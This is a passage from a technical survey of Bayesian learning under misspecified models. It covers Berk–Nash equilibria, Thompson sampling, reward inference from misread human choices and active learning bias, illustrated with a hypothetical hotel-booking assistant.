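So the patient seller charges the high price, collects evidence against it, switches to the low price, collects evidence against that, and keeps alternating forever. An ordinary learner gradually runs out of reasons to experiment, but this seller keeps experimenting because it always expects to find the answer soon.

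Her patience also costs her money. The middle price is the best of the three under the true profit function. The impatient seller, who ends up there without understanding why, loses 0.3 per unit of time, while the patient seller loses 1.3. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if one of the two profit functions had been true, a sufficiently patient seller would have ended up at the best price with certainty. Greater willingness to experiment therefore helps a learner whose list contains the truth, but it can permanently keep a learner away from the best action when the list excludes the truth.

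Even when the true intent is omitted, the learner's belief always converges if one of the two listed hypotheses fits at least as well as the other at every action, however patient the learner is. This condition holds when the true intent differs only slightly from a listed hypothesis, provided the difference appears only at actions that can tell the two hypotheses apart.

Another case in the same paper shows that convergence can still lead to the wrong action. A learner chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and believes the risky one's payoff is either high or low. If the true payoff is closer to the low value, the learner eventually gives up the risky action for good. Suppose the learner believes the risky action has a payoff of 10 or 0 and the safe one has a payoff of 3, but the risky action's true payoff is 4. Since 4 is closer to 0 than to 10, the learner abandons the better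 action.

### Behaviour that can last

In all these examples, belief determines action, action determines data, and data determine which hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo define the points at which this loop can come to rest. They do so for games with any number of players, but one learner is enough here. A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a way of behaving, possibly a mix of several actions, together with a belief that meets two conditions:

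1. Every action in the mix is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, where each action counts in proportion to how often the learner takes it.

The ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs. Here, a belief only has to be the best available fit to the data the behaviour produces. Actions the learner never takes have no weight in that fit, so the belief about them can be badly wrong.

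The seller's middle price is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. At that price, both hypotheses differ from the true profit by 0.3, so the definition allows a belief of one half in each, and the middle price maximizes current profit under that belief. The high price is not an equilibrium, because charging it makes the other hypothesis fit better.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium exists as long as the learner's hypotheses do not rule out things that actually happen. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. This second result applies to learners who maximize their current payoff, with small random shocks to payoffs. It extends to forward-looking learners under a further condition ensuring that they have nothing left to gain from experimenting. Neither version shows that behaviour will settle. A partial converse shows that a learner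 can reach a given equilibrium if the learner's best-fitting hypotheses agree about the actions it takes, but only if it starts from a suitable prior and may make mistakes that fade with time.

The lasting loss can be small, as one of their examples shows. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one. The best price is 2, which brings in 68 rather than 20. The monopolist assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. True sales are 42 minus 4 times the price, but the monopolist considers only lines that start between 33 and 40 and fall by 3 to 3.5 per unit of price. If the price is always 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, which makes the higher price look better. If the price is always 10, every best-fitting line makes the lower price look better. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges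 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The average loss is about 1.3 per period, or 2% of the best possible revenue.

Esponda and Pouzo's condition still allows some behaviour that can't last. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, drop the random shocks and study cases where several hypotheses fit equally well. For example, an urn might hold four white balls, one red and one blue, while the learner wrongly believes that no colour makes up more than half. Two compositions tie for the best fit: three white, two red and one blue, or three white, one red and two blue. Each red ball drawn favours the first and each blue ball favours the second, so the learner's belief keeps swinging between them.

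The learner will therefore not stick with an action that is best under only one of the tied hypotheses, because it will eventually come to favor the other. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack prove that if a learner settles on one action, that action must be optimal under each of the tied hypotheses. If several tied hypotheses predict the same results for the action, it need only be optimal for some belief over them. They call such an action a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium, and the result holds however patient the learner is.

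Conversely, they prove that if an action is the single best choice for every belief over its best-fitting hypotheses, a learner whose belief starts close enough to those hypotheses will very probably settle on that action and stay there. Only actions that meet this condition are stable in this way. A wrong belief of this kind can survive small disturbances.

Sometimes a learner cannot settle on any action. In an example from the same paper, another monopolist chooses a whole-number price from 3 to 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the monopolist believes the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The two hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally well, and the monopolist's belief swings between them. When it swings far enough towards the lower range, a price of 4 looks better. At that price three quarters of customers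 buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the monopolist returns to 5. Each return is a mistake, because the true revenue per customer is 2.5 at a price of 5 and 3 at a price of 4.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, track how often a learner has taken each action, since these frequencies determine which hypotheses fit best. They show that in some of the examples where Nyarko's seller and the patient seller cycle for ever, the share of time spent on each price converges. An observer could then predict the long-run average profit but not the price at a particular moment. In other examples, the shares never converge.

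### Thompson sampling between two wrong hypotheses

The sellers above take whichever action looks best, allowing for the value of information if they are patient. Thompson sampling chooses partly at random. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) works out every possible long-run outcome when Thompson sampling chooses between two actions and considers two hypotheses, both of which may be false.

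The outcome depends on whether the hypotheses recommend the same action and on which hypothesis each action's results favour. An action's results favour the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence from the truth when the learner takes that action. The table gives the average regret per step, where the "gap" is the true difference in average reward between the better and the worse action.

| Case | Condition | Long-run belief | Average regret |
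|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both hypotheses recommend the same action | Usually settles on the closer hypothesis, with no effect on behaviour | Zero if the action is the better one, otherwise the whole gap |
| Self-confirming | Each action's results favour the hypothesis that recommends it | Settles on either hypothesis, depending on early results | Zero or the whole gap |
| Uniform dominance | Both actions' results favour the same hypothesis | Settles on that hypothesis | Zero if it recommends the better action, otherwise the whole gap |
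| Self-defeating | Each action's results favour the hypothesis that recommends the other | Never settles | The gap times the share of steps spent on the worse action |

Suppose the hotel assistant uses Thompson sampling to decide whether to offer a cheap room or a central one, and learns from the user's ratings out of ten. It expects a user who wants a low price to give cheap rooms 8 and central rooms 4 on average, and a user who wants a good location to do the opposite. An average rating above 6 for either kind of room is therefore evidence that the user wants what that kind offers, and an average below 6 is evidence for the other intent.

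An example of the self-confirming case is a user who wants quiet and finds most rooms acceptable, rating cheap ones 7 and central ones 6.5. The early ratings determine which intent the assistant infers, and it then offers the same kind of room forever. If it offers central rooms, the user rates every booking half a point lower than a cheap room.

A user who finds most rooms too noisy might rate cheap rooms 5 and central rooms 4.5. Both ratings are below 6, so each tends to support the other intent, and the assistant keeps switching. In the long run, the evidence for the two intents must balance. Cheap rooms fall short of 6 by 1 point and central rooms by 1.5, so the assistant ends up offering cheap rooms 60% of the time. Its average regret is 40% of half a point, or 0.2, compared with 0.5 if it settled on central rooms.

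Even under uniform dominance, where one hypothesis predicts the user's rating of every action better than its rival does, that hypothesis can lead the assistant to choose the wrong action. Suppose the assistant expects a user who wants a low price to rate cheap rooms 8 and central rooms 7, and a user who wants a good location to rate them 4 and 5. The actual user rates them 6.5 and 7, so both ratings are closer to the low-price predictions. The assistant becomes sure that price matters most and offers cheap rooms, although this user prefers central ones.

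Dai and colleagues apply their classification to a monopolist who is unsure whether demand is high or low and is also wrong about how strongly it responds to price. If the monopolist underestimates that response, the self-defeating case can arise. At the high price, sales are lower than either hypothesis predicts, so the monopolist shifts towards believing that demand is low and lowers the price. Sales are then higher than either hypothesis predicts, so the monopolist shifts towards believing that demand is high and raises the price again. If the monopolist overestimates the response, this cycle is impossible, and belief settles on one hypothesis.

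A different exploration rule would not remove the problem, because it changes only how often the learner takes each action at a given belief. The truth and the listed hypotheses still determine which hypothesis an action's results favour.

A learner with more than two hypotheses will probably eliminate some of them. It can keep moving among all of them forever only if the average pushes cancel out at some belief. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the pushes point in random directions, such a belief exists with probability 2^(1−M) for M hypotheses, which is one half for two hypotheses but only about 0.2% for ten. Real hypotheses are related, so the exact figure means little for a particular assistant. A learner with a long list could also eliminate most of it and then cycle among the few that remain.

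### Would the learner not notice?

A seller who has changed her price a thousand times without reaching a conclusion ought to suspect that both her theories are wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues raise this objection in the 2017 paper and give two replies. The first is that any sequence of profits has some chance of occurring under the seller's theories. Endless cycling is very unlikely under both but doesn't contradict either, so a Bayesian need not reject them. The second is that their analysis can be read as a prediction of what happens before a less strictly Bayesian seller tests her model and gives it up.

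The first reply is correct that Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list and cannot reject them all, but this doesn't show that the error is hard to find. With σ = 1, after four units of time at the high price, the average profit differs from the nearer prediction by 3.4 standard errors. The impatient seller's error takes longer to detect, because her true profit is −0.3 and her prediction is 0, a difference that takes about a hundred units of time to reach three standard errors. The second reply is more convincing, because a seller who compared her profits with her predictions would discover either error.

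Whether a learner could notice the problem depends on how much data it has. The user who picks the cheap room 60% of the time does so in 30 of 50 choices, where 40 would be expected under the assistant's favoured intent. That is about 3.5 standard deviations too few, so a simple check would detect the mismatch just as the odds in favour of price pass a million to one. Six answers would give little sign of it, because even a user who really wanted the lowest price would pick the cheap room four times or fewer in about a third of such conversations.

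The objection also applies only to learners that fail to settle. An assistant in the self-confirming case becomes more certain over time and makes the same offer every time, so its behaviour does not reveal the problem. The ratings do, because they average 7 where the assistant expects 8. Practical tests for a missing hypothesis look for this kind of mismatch.

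## When the learner misreads the user's answers

Even if a learner starts with the right probability for the true intent, a wrong response model can make it certain of a different one. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The shop sells a cheap, dull packet and an expensive, flashy one with fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper compared both, so it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

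A hypothetical example shows how quickly misread choices can override a good prior. Suppose nine in ten shoppers care mainly about value, the rest like flashy packaging, and the robot's prior matches these proportions. Its model assumes that value-minded shoppers pick the flashy packet 20% of the time and the others 80% of the time, so each flashy purchase multiplies the odds that a shopper likes flashy packaging by four. The probability that the shopper likes it rises from 10% to 31% after one purchase, 64% after two and 99% after five. But if the shopper saw only the flashy packet each time, they would have bought it regardless of taste, so the probability should have stayed at 10%.

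### Why it can look like a wrong prior

After one purchase, the robot's belief is the same as if it had started with a sound response model and a prior of 31%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the answer, so an error by a factor of four has the same effect in either one. The two errors have different effects only with more data, because further answers can outweigh a wrong prior, but a wrong response model makes the robot misread each of those answers too.

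Some errors in the response model cannot be detected from the data, such as when careless answers look like weak preferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a broader result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018): a learner cannot recover both a person's preferences and their way of choosing from the same behaviour just by favouring the simplest joint explanation. For example, someone who always buys the flashy packet might love it and choose well, or hate it and choose as badly as possible.

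Designers who estimate a prior from earlier users' answers can run into the same problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) repeats a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons from a mixed population cannot identify the mix of preferences. Suppose half of a hotel's guests rank price above location and location above quiet, while the other half have the reverse order. The pooled answers to every pairwise question then split evenly, as they would if all the guests were indifferent and answered at random. Asking each guest to rank all three would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the mixed one would put location first.

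### Options the user never had

In the formula for approximately rational choice, the probability of a choice c depends on everything the person could have chosen instead:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β·R(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β·R(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

C is the *choice set*, the options available to the user. C is given when the user answers "A or B?", but the learner has to assume one when the user makes a purchase or gives a demonstration. If the user chooses something outside the assumed set, the learner can detect the error and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues therefore study only choices that belong to both the real set and the assumed one. They distinguish five classes of error, according to how the two sets overlap and whether the best option across both was available to the user.

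| Class | Robot's assumed set | Where the best option is | Robot's usual confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the person's set | Both sets | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | The person's set and more | Both sets | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlaps the person's | Both sets | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | The person's set and more | Robot's set only | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlaps the person's | Robot's set only | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

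There is no B1, because a robot that assumes only some of the person's options cannot assume one that the person lacks. The peanut shopper belongs in B2 if the cheap packet really was the better buy.

The figures come from simulations in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some containing lava. The robot starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The reward depends on lava, the goal and the number of steps. The robot knows the weight on the goal and starts with a uniform prior over the other two weights, which includes their true values. A simulated person demonstrates the best route in their own choice set. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid, 24 in all. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the person's real choice set, so a negative value means that the error happened to help. The median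 was zero in every class, so the error often made no difference to the robot's performance.

In A2 and B2, a robot that imagined too many rejected options was usually underconfident, though one might expect it to be overconfident. This may be because an extra option almost as good as the chosen one lowers the probability of the choice under the true intent but hardly changes it under an opposite intent. The robot then treats the choice as weaker evidence than it is.

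The regrets in A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign when the person would demonstrate the same route from a small choice set as from a larger one that contains it. If the person has the larger set and the robot assumes the smaller, the robot uses the belief that fits the smaller set when it should use the one that fits the larger. Swapping the sets swaps the beliefs and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. That condition is unlikely to hold in practice, because designers may consistently assume too many options or too few, in which case the regrets don't cancel out.

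B3 is much worse because the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. In one simulated case, the person has two poor routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes the person chose from a set that contains this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the rejected route. It therefore concludes that the person likes long routes and lava. This cannot happen in B2, where the robot's set includes any worse options the person turned down, or in A3, where the person chose the best option of all. The largest regret in B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3, and a few such large regrets account for much of the B3 average.

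A booking service could misread a user's choice if its log is wrong about which rooms the user saw. Suppose a user sees two rooms that score 2 and 3 out of 10 for quiet, and picks the quieter one. If the log lists the options' scores as 3, 7 and 9, the service will infer that the user prefers noisy rooms.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural bias in a fifth grid. The simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end point. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it also considers a route that avoids the lava but does not end at the goal. The person therefore demonstrates a long route through lava, and the robot assumes that they rejected the safe one. The robot's belief was too uncertain by 0.614 on the entropy scale, and its regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average. This is a single constructed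 case, so it shows that a small misunderstanding can cause high regret, but not how often it does.

They advise assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice would not have helped the peanut robot, which already assumed too many options.

### Biased users and users who are still learning

People also plan badly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including optimism, short-sightedness and overestimating one's control over events. They compared a learner that knew the person's bias with one that assumed ordinary noisy rationality. The second learner did so badly that it could have been better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior.

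In one example, a person who can plan only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward, unaware of a distant one. A learner that assumes the person can plan all the way ahead wrongly concludes that the distant reward is not worth much more than the nearby one. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

A bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whatever they wanted, and the learner gained 0.004 nats of information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour gave the learner 0.696 nats, about half of what it needed to identify the preferences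 with certainty.

People who are new to a task change their behaviour as they learn. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated a person learning by trial and error in a small grid with 25 possible rewards, each starting with a probability of 4%. A learner that treated the person's behaviour as fixed still gave the true reward a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. The early attempts misled it most, which is a reason to let people practise before recording them. A learner that accounted for the person's learning but assumed the wrong value for one parameter usually did much better. When the parameter's true value was 0.5, this learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

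*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. It first assumes only that the person's average regret falls to zero. The observer can then predict the person's best option by copying their latest choice, and its total regret exceeds the person's by at most one unit. But the observer cannot recover the rest of the preferences. Someone who always picks the same hotel may dislike all the others or like them equally well, so the observer cannot tell whether another hotel would suit them if the favourite were full.

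The observer can learn more if the person sometimes picks inferior options but picks better ones more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this as Boltzmann-rational choice, based on the person's estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values. If those estimates improve at a typical rate, the observer can recover all the rewards from the frequency of each choice, with an average error that shrinks to zero. However, the observer must know the rationality parameter β and wait until the person has tried every option.

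### How accurate the response model has to be

No response model will match people exactly, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for tasks with a continuous range of actions, where the learner chooses the reward weights that make the observed behaviour most likely.

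Hong and colleagues show that for any set of observations, any assumed response model and any small number ε, there is a possible human whose behaviour stays within a KL divergence of ε from the model, in every situation and for every reward. Each observed action is also the one this person was most likely to take. Yet the inferred weights are badly wrong, with a squared error that the theorem puts above half the largest squared distance between any two sets of weights. That constant seems too high, because an estimate in the middle of a range is never further than half the range from the truth, so its squared error is at most a quarter of that maximum. The conclusion that the error can be very large still holds.

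The construction adds a narrow spike of probability around each action in the data. Suppose users set a slider between 0 and 1, and the true user prefers low values but is oddly drawn to settings extremely close to 1. If the only observation is a setting of 1, the learner infers a preference for high values. The divergence is tiny because the spike is narrow. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the user's bias has to coincide with the recorded data.

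They also prove a reassuring result under two assumptions. One is that a single set of weights best explains the data under the person's true behaviour. The other is *strong log-concavity*: as the weights vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, in both the true and the assumed model. Then, on average over data sets,

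squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between true and assumed behaviour

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters, calculated at the true weights. The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so halving the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Strong log-concavity rules out an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task in which an action does this. When there are several weights, the condition also fails in some simple cases. For example, if a user chooses between two equally noisy rooms, the probability of the answer does not depend on the weight on noise, so it has no curvature in that direction. Hong and colleagues suspect weaker assumptions would be enough.

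In their experiments, the learner has to infer only one number, so this difficulty does not arise. In one task, a version of the game Lunar Lander, the learner infers the position of the landing pad. They trained a model to imitate ten human players, treated it as the true human, and gave the learner response models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation model itself. The error in the inferred position fell as the response model improved, and small errors in the response model never led to very large errors in the inferred position.

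Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, and assume the learner sees the person's complete behaviour with no sampling error. They define a distance between two rewards that is 0 if both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and 1 if the orders are opposite. A response model is robust at level ε only if the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward, for every true reward under consideration.

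By this standard, the usual models have no guarantee at any level below 0.5 if the assumed discount rate, which represents the person's impatience, is wrong by any amount. This is because a reward can include a large bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it. These cancel at the true discount rate and do not affect behaviour, but at a slightly different rate they leave a remainder, which can outweigh the person's real preferences if the bonus is large enough. The same result holds for errors about how actions change the world.

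A third result covers small errors in the observed behaviour. If every reward is possible, no response model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward gives a guarantee below 1. Two people with very weak and exactly opposite preferences both choose almost at random, so even a tiny error can make the learner confuse them. This confusion can matter because a careless person with strong preferences also chooses almost at random.

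An error in β, by contrast, does no harm in Skalse and Abate's framework, where the learner has complete data and can choose a reward of any size. The error only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. A learner with six answers and a fixed list of intents cannot compensate by rescaling the reward. If it overestimates β, it gives each mistaken answer too much weight, which is consistent with the finding that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

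Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between reward weights. Doubling every weight can put the new weights far from the originals without changing any decision, and two tiny opposite rewards are close together even though they lead to opposite actions. They also object that many rewards usually explain the same behaviour equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity holds.

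These criticisms are fair, but the negative results describe the worst case, where one pair of rewards, however implausible, is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and note that restricting the possible rewards could restore the guarantee. If the true reward has a 95% probability of belonging to a set of likely rewards, and the response model is robust within that set, a learner that considers only rewards in that set will infer a reward close to the true one at least 95% of the time. A good prior can therefore protect against some errors in the response model. The results on discounting and the effects of actions do not apply to a one-off choice between two hotel rooms, because the choice does not change which situation comes next. They are more relevant to a robot that plans a sequence of movements.

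According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), misreading a person's behaviour does limited damage if the behaviour matches what the response model predicts for some reward close to the true one. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as that nearby reward, apart from ordinary estimation error. This covers people who slightly misunderstand the task or whose noise level differs moderately from the assumed one, but not people whose behaviour only a very different reward could explain, such as the simulated person who seemed to like lava.

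### Users who don't yet know what they want

Most of these studies assume that the user already has settled preferences when the learner asks. Suppose the hotel assistant correctly gives each of its three intents a probability of one third, and asks whether quiet matters most. The user would be miserable in a noisy room but has never thought about noise, so says no. If the assistant treats answers as 80% reliable, the probability of quiet falls to 11%. The user gives the same answer when asked again, which lowers the probability to 3%. A better response model would give both answers almost no weight.

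Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, propose CoPref, a model in which each user has a preferred value for every relevant feature of a product but can state or use only the values they have become aware of. The model borrows three categories of features from economics. For *search* features, such as price, a question is enough. For *experience* features, users have to see examples before they know what they like. For *credence* features, such as the difference between two technical fabrics, they need an explanation.

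To test the idea, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions without help, and 44% asked for both kinds of help at some point. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so the study does not show that these preferences were stable or led to better purchases. People also needed different kinds of help with the same feature, which makes it difficult to build one response model for everybody.

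Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which a language model talks to a simulated CoPref user for up to five turns and recommends five items. It has 100 users each for clothes, films and books. The user picks one of the five items, judging only by the features they have learned to care about, and the model and user succeed if that item is the right one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to CoPref users. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a question was enough to reveal any preference, but 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. The best result for any of the five models in any domain was 56%. The instructions described the three categories, yet the models typically gave no technical explanations.

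Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised the share of preferences its users became aware of from 44% to 61%, and its success rate from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better than these five. The benchmark itself may also account for some of the low scores, because the software that identified which features a question concerned was only 74% accurate.

Like the older models, CoPref makes the simplifying assumption that each simulated user has a fixed target item and only discovers more about it. Real users may change their minds. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, includes users who ask for something that no available product offers and then settle for something else. A learner that assumes one fixed intent would think the second request contradicts the first, although the user answered truthfully both times.

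## How choosing informative questions can deepen the error

A learner that chooses its own questions uses its beliefs twice, first to predict which question will be most informative and then to interpret the answer. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that a wrong belief can therefore harm both steps. The learner misreads some answers and fails to ask the questions whose answers would correct its belief.

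### The hotel assistant asks about price

The hotel assistant starts with a probability of 0.90 for price, 0.09 for location and 0.01 for quiet, and it can ask only whether price matters most or whether quiet does. It expects a yes to the price question with probability 0.74, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.827 bits. Of this, 0.722 bits would remain even if it knew the user's intent, because one answer in five is wrong. The expected information from the price question is the difference, 0.105 bits. For the quiet question it is only 0.012 bits, so the assistant asks about price.

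With this response model, a question's score depends only on how probable the assistant considers the intent it asks about. The score is highest when that probability is one half and falls towards zero as it approaches zero or one. The assistant therefore has little reason to ask about an intent it has almost dismissed.

Suppose the user wants quiet and every answer is accurate. The table shows the assistant's beliefs and the two scores after each answer.

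| Answers so far | Price | Location | Quiet | Score of price question (bits) | Score of quiet question (bits) | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.105 | 0.012 | Price |
| 1 | 69.2% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 0.239 | 0.035 | Price |
| 2 | 36.0% | 57.6% | 6.4% | 0.258 | 0.070 | Price |
| 3 | 12.3% | 78.9% | 8.8% | 0.125 | 0.093 | Price |
| 4 | 3.4% | 86.9% | 9.7% | 0.039 | 0.102 | Quiet |
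| 5 | 2.6% | 67.4% | 30.0% | 0.030 | 0.236 | Quiet |
| 6 | 1.4% | 35.5% | 63.1% | | | |

The assistant asks about price four times, and the user says no each time. By then it has dropped its first wrong assumption and is 87% sure that the user wants a good location, which is also wrong. It asks about quiet only after this, and two more answers make quiet the most likely preference.

If the assistant had asked about quiet from the start, four accurate answers would have raised its probability to 72%, and six would have raised it to 98%. At the fourth question, the assistant scores the price question slightly higher than the quiet question, at 0.125 bits against 0.093. But for a user who wants quiet, an answer about price raises the log-probability of quiet by 0.02 bits on average, while an answer about quiet raises it by 0.95.

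The long run of price questions depends on the assistant having only two questions to choose from. If it could also ask about location, it would do so after the second answer, and its belief in location would never rise above 58%.

If quiet is left off the list altogether, the quiet question scores zero, because the two remaining intents predict the same answers to it. An assistant that chooses questions by expected information gain then has no reason to ask it, even though this user would say yes 80% of the time, a surprise that could reveal the missing intent.

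### An option that is almost never tried

The hotel assistant does eventually ask about quiet, because the price question stops being informative. Cai and colleagues give an extreme case in which a learner almost never makes the choice that would correct its error. The learner uses Thompson sampling for T steps, with a fixed number of options, each equally likely to be safe or risky. A safe option gives a reward half the time, and the learner knows this. A risky option gives a reward either three quarters or one quarter of the time. The two kinds of risky option are actually equally common, but the learner's prior gives each risky option only a 1/T² chance of being the better kind.

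If at least one safe option is available, Thompson sampling takes a risky one only when its random draw makes a risky option look good. With ten options and 100 steps, the chance of this ever happening is at most 10%. About 94% of ten-option sets contain both a safe option and a good risky one, and in those sets the learner loses a quarter of a success per step while it stays with the safe option. A longer run doesn't reduce the average loss, because the chance of ever trying a risky option in T steps is at most 10/T.

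Correcting the belief would take little evidence. At T = 100, about 17 tries of a good risky option would bring its odds to even on average, but the learner never makes those tries. However, the example makes the prior worse as the run gets longer. If the chance instead stayed at 1 in 10,000 and five options were risky, the learner would first try one after about 2,000 steps on average.

A learner that picked options by expected information gain would avoid this problem. It has nothing left to learn about the safe options, so the expected gain from a risky one is always at least a little higher. However, choosing this way can limit the learner's questions to a narrow range of cases.

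### The best questions for the wrong model

Suppose a hotel assistant is learning how much noise annoys a user, and can ask the user to rate their annoyance at any noise level from 0 to 1. The user's annoyance is the square of the noise level, but the assistant assumes it is proportional to the noise level and tries to learn the slope. An error in a rating affects the estimated slope least at the loudest level, so the question with the highest expected information gain is always about that level.

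At the loudest level, the user's annoyance is 1, so the assistant settles on a slope of 1. It then predicts an annoyance of 0.5 at half the maximum noise, but the true value is 0.25. If it had asked about random noise levels, it would have settled on a slope of 0.75. That slope is also wrong, but its average squared error over the whole range is 0.0125, compared with 0.033 for a slope of 1. Asking more questions about the loudest level makes the assistant more confident in a slope of 1 without making its predictions more accurate.

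These questions would be fine if the assistant had correctly assumed a square law with an unknown multiplier. The loudest level would still be the most informative, and the multiplier learned there would give the right prediction at every other level. Generalising from a few extreme cases depends on having a correct model, because a wrong one can fit those cases and still fail on the rest.

The example is a variation on one from Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. They define *active learning bias* by comparing the prediction error after adaptively chosen questions with the lowest error that any hypothesis on the learner's list could achieve:

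active learning bias = (error after adaptive questions ÷ error of the best-fitting hypothesis) − 1

Both errors are averages over the cases the learner will have to predict, which may differ from those it asked about. A value of zero means no bias, and 0.2 means 20% more error than necessary. In the noise example the value is 1.67, using squared error and ignoring random variation in the ratings. By Berk's theorem, a learner that asks random questions settles on the best-fitting hypothesis in the long run, so any excess error that remains after many questions comes from how the learner chose them.

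### Where the idea came from

Statisticians have known about a version of this problem since at least 1959, when George Box and Norman Draper published a paper on experimental design. Sugiyama demonstrated it in machine learning in 2005, in *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*. He fitted a quadratic curve to 100 noisy points, which were either drawn at random from the range of interest or spread according to the standard active learning method. The true curve was either exactly quadratic or had an added cubic term. The table gives the average prediction error, multiplied by 1,000.

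| True curve | Random points | Standard active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.60 | 1.34 |
| Quadratic plus a small cubic term | 2.62 | 3.27 |
| Quadratic plus a large cubic term | 6.87 | 303 |

When the model was right, active learning roughly halved the error. The small cubic term barely changed how the curve looks on a graph, but it made active learning worse than random sampling. With the large term, the error was 44 times as high. This is probably because the standard method favours widely spread points, and a cubic term grows fastest far from the centre.

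Sugiyama found much smaller differences on eight practical data sets. Active learning had a higher average error than random sampling on four of them, by up to 26%, and a lower one on the other four, by up to 12%. The factor of 44 came from a curve chosen to expose the problem, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect on error.

A year later, Bach's *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* showed that the bias can persist even as data accumulates. The analysis covers a large family of models, including logistic regression, a common model of yes-or-no choices. If the model is wrong and the learner's questions are unrepresentative, the estimates generally converge to different values than they would with representative data. Bach also noted that many researchers had already reported cases where popular methods, such as asking the questions whose answers the model predicts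 with least certainty, did worse than random selection.

### Simulated regressions

Sloman and colleagues studied Bayesian learners that choose questions by expected information gain, which Sugiyama and Bach did not. They began with linear regression. In their simulations, the true relationship is a quadratic with a lot of random variation, and the learner asks for 100 values, one at a time, at inputs between 0 and 100. The learner assumes a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. Each comparison with random questions averages over 1,000 simulated experiments.

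When the learner assumed a quadratic or a cubic, adaptive and random questions both led to the lowest achievable error, and adaptive questions got there faster. But when the learner assumed a straight line, adaptive questions led to a higher error than random ones. Assuming a cubic did no lasting harm because the true function was a quadratic, and the cubic model includes every quadratic as a special case.

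The bias was also larger in experiments where the straight line was a worse approximation. Sloman and colleagues measured the misfit by the KL divergence of the best-fitting line from the true relationship, averaged over the inputs to be predicted. They found the same pattern when the learner assumed a quadratic and the truth was cubic.

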